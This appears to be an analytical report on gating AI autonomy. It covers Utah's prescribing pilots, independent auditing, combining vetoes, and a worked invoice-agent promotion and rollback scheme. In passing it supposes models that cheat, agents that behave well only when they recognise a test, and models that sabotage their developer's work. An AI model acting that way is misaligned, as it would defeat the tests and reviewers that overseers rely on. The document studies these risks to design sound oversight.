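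Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one seven months after it began. The later phases may not count as having meaningful human review under a proposed Utah law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which the state posted on 24 November. It treats review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and has the authority to reject it. Review doesn't qualify if it covers only a sample, happens afterwards, or is done by someone with too many cases or too little time.

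By that definition, phases two and three have no meaningful review. The draft would still permit them, but only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and whoever controlled the system could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider. This classification is fair because checking renewals afterwards helps officials decide whether to continue, but may come too late for a patient who has already taken the pills.

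### Nolla's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots, covering prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. Nolla Health's acne system goes further than Doctronic's because it can diagnose a patient and start a treatment.

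*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) gives the patient counts at which physician review changes in Nolla's pilot. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew a prescription that a doctor wrote | Diagnose acne and prescribe a cream or gel |
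| Prior approval | First 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Serious harm still plausible at each gate | 1.2%, then 0.24% | 3%, then 0.6% |

Nolla's smaller numbers are defensible because its AI may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, and must block or refer children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. A bad rash from one of these treatments is less serious than a wrong dose of a blood thinner, which can be fatal.

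The state's FAQ also lists pass marks for pilots of this type, though some details differ from Becker's account. At first, two independent physicians review every prescription. A pilot can apply to advance only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, in which the system must not prescribe.

The 95% mark can separate good systems from bad ones fairly well. A system whose decisions doctors accept 98% of the time has about a 98% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases, compared with about 6% for a system they accept 90% of the time. The better system is therefore about 17 times as likely to pass, at least for mistakes that doctors can see. The rule also needs to define agreement, because Doctronic's early results would fail if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%) but pass if either physician's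 approval were enough (97%).

Requiring no missed hard stops makes sense because one miss can matter more than ten disagreements about the strength of a cream. But few patients will trigger a hard stop. If only five of the first 100 did and the system caught all five, it could still miss as many as 45% of hard stops in the long run. The state could have testers pose as a few hundred patients who should be refused, at little cost and without endangering anyone.

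These pilots also have a clearer rollback than Doctronic's agreement does. The company must report a severe adverse event or a critical failure within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review. If Doctronic misses an obligation, the state can ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate.

### What an audit certifies

A doctor who reviews a renewal decides whether one output is right. An auditor checks whether a company's system, or its account of that system, meets a stated standard. If Utah's reviewers confirmed that physicians had accepted 97% of renewals, as calculated by the company's method, they would have verified the company's report, but the renewals could still be unsafe in ways that concordance does not measure.

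Companies can easily blur this difference when they announce that they have passed an audit. In January 2025 Anthropic announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires a company to have policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct problems. A company can do all of this properly and still build a model that cheats. The certificate is some evidence that the company would notice and respond to such a problem, but poor evidence that one of its agents can safely pay invoices alone.

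The auditor's access matters as much as the standard. Doctronic's monthly reports must include excerpts from a random sample of cases, but Doctronic draws the sample. The agreement also requires the company to log every decision and keep the log available for review, so an auditor could draw a sample independently. That would be better even if the company is honest, because its software might leave out the cases that went wrong, such as sessions that crashed.

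### The Gujarat experiment

Another problem is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. State rules required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

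*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers revisited a random sample of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

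Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Even if every violation they reported was real, they passed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. A clean audit therefore had an evidence ratio of at most about 1.1.

The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. If the improvement was the same for particulates, they would have passed about 18% of violators, and the ratio would have risen to as much as 5.7. Some auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully under the new rules and kept misreporting under the old ones, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character.

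Average pollution at the plants also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. Similarly, a gate trigger that an unsafe system can't fake gives its developer a reason to make the system safer.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether most of the effect came from the random assignment, the central payment, the repeat measurements or the bonuses. A regulator that copied only one of these changes might see a much smaller effect.

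### Audits of AI developers

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Illinois could improve this arrangement without changing what the auditors examine. Developers could pay into a fund, a public body could choose the auditor, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests. Utah could do the same with its reviewers. Its independent review already uses volunteers, whom the company doesn't pay, but volunteers can't read thousands of cases a month.

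However, AI is harder to audit than chimney smoke, because two competent groups can examine the same model and reach different conclusions in good faith. A repeat visit exposes a dishonest smoke auditor because competent engineers measuring the same smoke should get nearly the same number. For AI, repeat checks would work best on parts of the audit with a definite answer, such as whether a filter blocked a given attack or whether a log contains every session. Few people have the skills to audit a frontier model, and picking an auditor at random is a bad idea if half the people on the list aren't competent.

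*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they verify the developer's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

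The levels would make audit results much easier to use in a trigger, because requiring a level would set a minimum for how thorough the audit must be. Without that minimum, "an independent auditor approved the system" could mean a month of testing or an afternoon of interviews. A gate that gives an agent control of a bank account should require a higher level than one that lets it draft letters. The level wouldn't measure how well the system had done, so the trigger would still need its own pass mark.

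Anthropic's risk reports have provided an early trial of outside review. In October 2025 the company published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, together with a review by METR, which agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible and disagreed with parts of the argument. Those disagreements make the review more believable, because an auditor who examines a long and uncertain argument closely will usually find steps to dispute.

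Under its policy of February 2026, Anthropic will bring in outside reviewers in certain circumstances. They should have expertise in AI safety and no major conflicts of interest. They will see the report with few or no redactions and comment on it publicly. Anthropic still chooses the reviewers. Publishing their comments makes this less of a problem, because other experts can notice a weak review, but those experts can't see the redacted evidence it may depend on. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors. But it needs the companies' cooperation to get access, and a harsh reviewer could worry about losing that access.

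Limited access also restricts what a reviewer can confirm. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview, so some of its conclusions were only as reliable as Anthropic's answers. Reviewers with access to the training records and monitoring logs could check such answers.

The outside reviewers cannot hold a release and, unlike the monitoring boards in drug trials, depend on what the company gives them. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement and keep the final decision by promising not to widen a model's use until the review is public and the company has answered the main objections in writing.

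## Combining triggers into a rule

Reviewers can find a misread invoice, adversarial tests can show that an agent falls for fraud, and auditors can notice missing logs, but each misses most of what the others catch. A firm therefore needs several measures at a gate, and a rule for what to do when their results conflict.

### Averages and vetoes

The obvious rule is to average the measures. Suppose a firm scores two invoice agents out of 100 on each of four measures, weights the measures equally, and promotes any agent that averages at least 75.

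| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary invoices | 99 | 90 |
| Sales growth | 98 | 30 |
| Customer satisfaction | 95 | 75 |
| Fraudulent invoices caught | 20 | 98 |
| Average | 78 | 73 |
| Geometric mean | 65.5 | 66.7 |

The firm promotes Agent A, which pays four out of five fraudsters. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that changing the weights cannot solve this problem as long as the other measures have any weight. Even if catching fraud had 60% of the weight, an agent that scored 0 on it and 100 on everything else would average 40 and beat an agent that scored 39 on everything.

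*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) gives a real example of one measure offsetting another. It scores facial recognition systems with a weighted average. After one attempted fix, the gap in false negatives between demographic groups widened slightly, from 0.694 to 0.701. The overall score still rose from 0.48 to 0.52 because two other components had improved, and the recommended response became milder. Alsayed chose the weights by judgement and does not intend the score to be the only basis for the decision.

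*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and penalises a low score more heavily than an arithmetic mean does. It puts Agent B just ahead in the table. But the geometric mean penalises slow sales as heavily as missed fraud, so the paper adds rules that block a release regardless of the score.

A better approach is to make every safety condition a veto. Lonkar would use an average only to rank systems that have already met all of them. In *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, the safety condition rather than the score set the limit for 20 of the software projects assessed. Vetoes make measurement errors more serious, though, and the safety ratings in that scheme depend on which of a project's files the assessment included. If a result is missing, the firm should keep the agent at its current stage until someone supplies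 the result, but it should not treat the gap as proof of danger.

### How much another test adds

The earlier test, which 95% of safe agents and 30% of unsafe ones pass, has an evidence ratio of 3.2. If several such tests are independent, their ratios multiply.

Now suppose that a fifth of unsafe agents share a flaw that every test misses, perhaps because they behave well whenever they recognise a test. The other four fifths must then pass any one test 12.5% of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The share of unsafe agents that pass *k* tests is

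0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^k

The table starts from a 10% risk and assumes that safe agents' results are independent.

| Tests passed | Ratio, independent tests | Remaining risk | Ratio, shared blind spot | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.4% | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.1% | 4.2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 32 | 0.35% | 4.3 | 2.5% |

With the blind spot, the third test stops almost no additional unsafe agents but rejects another 5% of the safe ones. The firm would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as an auditor's review of real payments.

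Every veto also holds back some safe agents. If each of ten independent conditions passes 95% of them, only 60% will pass all ten. Adding conditions also increases the sample sizes needed, because 95% confidence in each of five limits doesn't give 95% confidence in all five. Lonkar suggests, as one remedy, dividing the permitted 5% error among the conditions. If each of five conditions is allowed 1%, showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes 4,603 cases without a failure per condition instead of 2,995.

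### A return on investment as a condition

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a model for handing a company's IT operations to AI agents in phases. To move to the next phase, the company must keep an indicator on target for 30 days, pass a compliance audit and, once agents are active, show a sufficient measured return. The return is the yearly net savings divided by the yearly cost of running and governing the agents. To enter phase 3, for example, the agents must diagnose the root causes of incidents with over 90% accuracy and achieve a return above 1.5. The next transition raises the minimum return to 2. Goujon presents these figures as design targets, not measurements.

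In this model a high return cannot make up for a failed audit. The return condition is also useful in itself, because a company has no reason to expose anyone to the risks of an expansion that would lose money. But it can weaken a gate. Suppose the company combines the test above with a sales target that 60% of safe agents and 70% of unsafe ones reach. If the results are independent, 57% of safe agents and 21% of unsafe ones pass both, so the ratio of the pass rates drops from 3.2 to 2.7.

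A company can also raise its return by supervising less. In Goujon's central scenario, agents save €1.69 million a year, supervision and errors cost 26% of that, and the return is 2.78. If supervision and errors cost 59%, the return would be 1.54, and managers could reach the floor of 2 by spending about €208,000 a year less on supervision. Goujon deducts the cost of errors, but sets each one at only twice what a person would have cost to handle the event, so a rare disaster would hardly affect the return.

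The company should therefore decide how much supervision the next stage needs before it calculates whether the stage would be profitable. It can then use the return to judge whether expansion is worth attempting, but not whether it is safe.

### Slow promotion and fast rollback

Factories have long had rules for when an inspector can stop checking every unit. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge. The inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row have no defects, and then checks only a fraction of them. If the inspector then finds a single defect, he or she goes back to checking every unit.

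Suppose a clerk checks every invoice until the agent gets 300 in a row right, and then checks one in 20 at random. If the agent gets a share *p* of invoices wrong, full checking lasts on average

[1 − (1 − p)^300] / [p × (1 − p)^300] invoices,

and the sampling that follows lasts 1/(0.05 × p). An agent that gets 0.1% wrong is fully checked for about 350 invoices and then sampled for 20,000, so in the long run the clerk checks 7% of its work. For an agent that gets 2% wrong, full checking lasts about 21,400 invoices and sampling only 1,000, so the clerk checks 96%. Provided the clerk notices the mistakes, the plan adjusts the checking to the agent without anyone having to judge how good it is.

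*MIL-STD-1916*, which the US Department of Defense (1996) issued for its suppliers, includes a similar plan. Full inspection also resumes if production stops for more than three operating days or the product's configuration changes. After a critical defect, inspectors must check everything made since the last good unit they found. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (2024) keeps most of this text for civilian use.

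For goods inspected in batches, SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows a similar imbalance. Tightened inspection starts when two batches out of five are rejected and ends only after five in a row are accepted. The *MIL-STD-1916* version also requires the supplier to correct the cause, which is sensible because five good batches may only be luck.

Several schemes for AI have the same asymmetry. *HAIF* (2026), written for teams of people and AI, recommends at least three, five and then eight work cycles before successive promotions, but lets any team member demote the AI immediately. The team must also demote the AI if they no longer have the capacity to check its work. *ARC* (2026), a set of rules for robots, suspends a robot automatically after a near miss or minor injury, and revokes its permission after an injury that needs treatment.

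If the thresholds for promotion and demotion are too close together, luck alone can move an agent up and down every few weeks. Shajari suggests a gap between the thresholds or a cool-down period. Another option is a step milder than demotion, like San Francisco's provisional status, when poor results may only be bad luck.

### Resets, waivers and appeals

Zhu and Cai treat an agent as a combination of the model, the software around it, its environment and whoever gives it authority, so a change to any of these can make old evidence irrelevant. Lonkar requires a new qualification after a change to the model, the prompt, the validation rules or even the risk threshold. Under Shajari's policy, expired evidence cannot support a promotion. A change counts as a promotion if it lets through even one consequential request that the old limits would have blocked, which would stop a manager from quietly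 raising a payment limit.

If an agent loses weeks of autonomy after every small repair, its developers will put repairs off. The firm should repeat only the tests whose results a change could affect.

An agent should never be able to promote itself. Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise even a return to a level the agent has lost. Goujon requires two signatures to loosen a policy, one from the person who sets the business objectives and one from an auditor who doesn't write policies in that area. Either of them can tighten it alone, with immediate effect.

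Managers can reasonably waive a commercial condition, because the firm risks only its own money, but they should not be able to waive a safety condition. If an emergency forces an exception, someone outside the team should approve it, with a lower payment limit and an end date. A team should be able to appeal a rollback, for example because the supplier made the mistake, but the clerk should keep approving payments until the appeal succeeds.

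Goujon treats a check that never refuses anything as a warning sign. Suppose a check refuses 8% of safe agents and 95% of unsafe ones, and one agent in ten is unsafe. It should refuse about 17% of agents overall. It would approve twenty in a row only about 3% of the time, so a firm with that record should ask whether anyone is applying the rule.

### The invoice agent's gate

Suppose the invoice firm now receives 20,000 invoices a month for £500 or less. A clerk takes three minutes to check each one, at a cost of £1, so the checks cost £20,000 a month. The firm decides that ordinary mistakes may cost at most half that amount once the agent pays alone. Assuming that every wrong payment loses the full £500, the highest tolerable error rate is

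£10,000 / (20,000 × £500) = 0.1%, or one payment in 1,000.

By the rule of three, 3,000 payments with no serious mistakes would support that limit. The firm instead requires 4,750 reviewed payments with no more than one serious mistake, which holds back fewer safe agents. Two auditors spend about three weeks reviewing the agent's drafts as they were before the clerk corrected them.

The number of clean payments needed depends on the payment limit:

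clean payments = 3 × payments a month × payment limit / tolerable monthly loss

The firm can therefore start sooner with a lower limit. If 8,000 of the invoices are for £100 or less, 240 payments without a mistake are enough for those, or 380 with at most one mistake. The auditors can review 380 payments in under two days.

The firm also receives 500 larger invoices a month, for up to £50,000 each. The formula requires 7,500 clean payments, so the auditors would have to review every larger invoice for 15 months. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when failures are rare and severe, an agent may never be able to earn wider autonomy from its own record. The clerk therefore continues to approve the larger invoices.

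Invoices from one supplier tend to be right or wrong together. The auditors therefore spread their sample across as many suppliers as possible, and the clerk approves the first three invoices from any supplier not in the sample.

Because a random sample contains hardly any fraud, the firm tests for it separately. It expects 20 attempts a month. The bank blocks payments of more than £1,000 in total to a new supplier or a changed account until the clerk has confirmed the details. If the firm will tolerate £1,000 a month in losses from fraud, the agent may miss 5% of attempts:

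20 × £1,000 × 5% = £1,000

Fraudsters will repeat whatever works, so the limit has to hold for each type of fraud, not only on average. The firm tests five types: changed bank details, duplicate invoices, invented suppliers, inflated amounts and hidden instructions. With a permitted error of 1% for each type, the agent must catch all 90 examples of each, 450 in total. An agent that misses one in 1,000 would still fail the test about a third of the time, so the firm allows one retry with new examples.

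After promotion, auditors check 1,000 random payments a month, which costs £1,000. If they find a serious mistake, they also check other recent payments to that supplier. The agent returns to full approval after one action outside its permissions or two serious mistakes within a month.

| Agent's true error rate | At least one mistake in a month's sample | Two or more, causing a rollback |
|---|---|---|
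| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 99.95% |

An agent exactly at the limit of one in 1,000 would have about an 84% chance of a rollback within six months. After a rollback, the firm has to find and correct the cause, and then the agent has to pass the whole gate again to regain its permissions.

| Change | What the firm requires |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or tool | The clerk approves everything until the agent passes on the saved invoices and on new fraud tests |
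| New currency or type of supplier | The clerk approves those invoices until they have a sample of their own |
| Twice as many invoices | The same tolerable loss now requires 9,500 reviewed payments |
| Six months since the last approval | The permission lapses unless the audits found at most one mistake in 6,000 payments |

The last condition supports an error rate below 0.08%, so the routine audits provide enough evidence for renewal.

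None of these samples can rule out a rare disaster, such as the agent finding a manager's password and emptying the account. The firm limits the damage by giving the agent a separate account that holds only one day's payments. If the average invoice is £120, that is about £110,000.

### Fixed thresholds against judgement

Supporters of fixed thresholds argue that a team can plan for a known target and managers can't lower it when a promising agent is waiting. Lonkar would fix the limits before anyone sees the test results and forbid relaxing them afterwards. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) instead bases progress on demonstrated reliability, alignment and operational safety, without setting figures. That approach can suit many kinds of agent, but a manager under pressure can easily decide that an agent has shown enough.

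The other side replies that many thresholds are guesses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a proposal to promote agents once people approve about 95% of their actions unchanged, but finds no measurement behind the figure. *ARC* requires 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and describes these numbers as unvalidated. Both sides can cite Anthropic's move away from fixed triggers. Anthropic made the change because the triggers had proved ambiguous, and it did so when its models were close to reaching them.

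Even a guessed threshold is useful if other people can test it. A requirement for "demonstrated reliability" is too vague for anyone to calculate an evidence ratio. The *ARC* rule is specific enough, since it allows at most one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that averages one intervention every 400 hours has a 74% chance of passing, and one that averages one every 100 hours has a 9% chance, so the evidence ratio is about 8.

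Fixed rules miss problems their writers did not foresee. The testers who felt something was wrong with GPT-4o had no failed metric to support them. The firm can allow for such doubts by letting people overrule a pass but not a failure. The table shows what happens to the 4,750-payment test under different arrangements.

| Who can overrule the test | Safe agents promoted | Unsafe agents promoted | Evidence ratio |
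|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 92% | 5% | 18 |
| Managers promote half of all agents that fail | 96% | 52.5% | 1.8 |
| Managers promote half of the safe agents that fail and 5% of the unsafe ones | 96% | 9.75% | 10 |
| Reviewers hold back half of the unsafe agents that pass and 10% of the safe ones | 83% | 2.5% | 33 |

Letting managers excuse failures nearly halves the ratio, even when their judgement is very good, because the test stops far more unsafe agents than safe ones. Reviewers who can only hold an agent back improve the ratio but delay some safe agents. If a threshold was badly chosen, the firm should change it for later agents, not for the one that has just failed.

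### The cost of waiting

Delay can do more harm than wasting clerks' time. Judging by Waymo's record, replacing 100 million of its miles with human driving would have caused about 21 more serious crashes. People who want faster deployment argue that regulators notice the crashes a new system causes but not the ones it would have prevented. The counterargument is that nobody could know beforehand which company would have Waymo's record and which would have Cruise's. Waiting helps to tell such companies apart only if it produces evidence about their safety.

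A simple comparison shows how long a wait is worthwhile. Let *r* be the chance that the agent is unsafe and *s* the share of unsafe agents that the extra evidence would stop. Let *h* be the net loss per payment from an unsafe agent, *t* the number of months it would run before a rollback, *c* the saving per payment from a safe agent and *m* the months of waiting. If the number of payments a month is constant, waiting pays when

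r × s × h × t > (1 − r) × c × m

Suppose *r* is 10%, *s* is 95% and *c* is £1. An unsafe agent gets 2% of payments wrong. With £500 at stake, *h* is £10 (2% of £500) minus the £1 saved on checking, or £9. The table assumes that the fault would otherwise run for a month. It leaves out the cost of the reviews and of safe agents that fail by bad luck.

| Loss per wrong payment | Longest worthwhile wait |
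|---|---|
| £100 | 3 days |
| £500 | 4 weeks |
| £10,000 | 21 months |

The firm would wait under two days for £100 invoices and about three weeks for £500 invoices, both within these limits. But if weekly audits would catch the fault within a week, the longest worthwhile wait for £500 invoices falls to about a week. The firm could then hire more auditors to finish the reviews sooner, or accept a higher tolerable loss and review fewer payments. Good monitoring and a fast rollback can replace some of the waiting when losses are small and recoverable.

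They can't do so when the harm is irreversible or takes years to appear, because *h* or *t* is then very large. The result also depends heavily on *r*, which people who want to advance will tend to underestimate. *h* must include what suppliers and other outsiders would lose, or the firm will save its own money by exposing them to the risk.

Lonkar applies a similar comparison to each document. If a clerk catches nine mistakes in ten, a £1 check on a £500 invoice pays for itself when the chance of a mistake is above 0.22%. For a £10,000 invoice, the threshold is 0.011%. The firm can therefore let the agent pay most small invoices alone and send the large or doubtful ones to the clerk.
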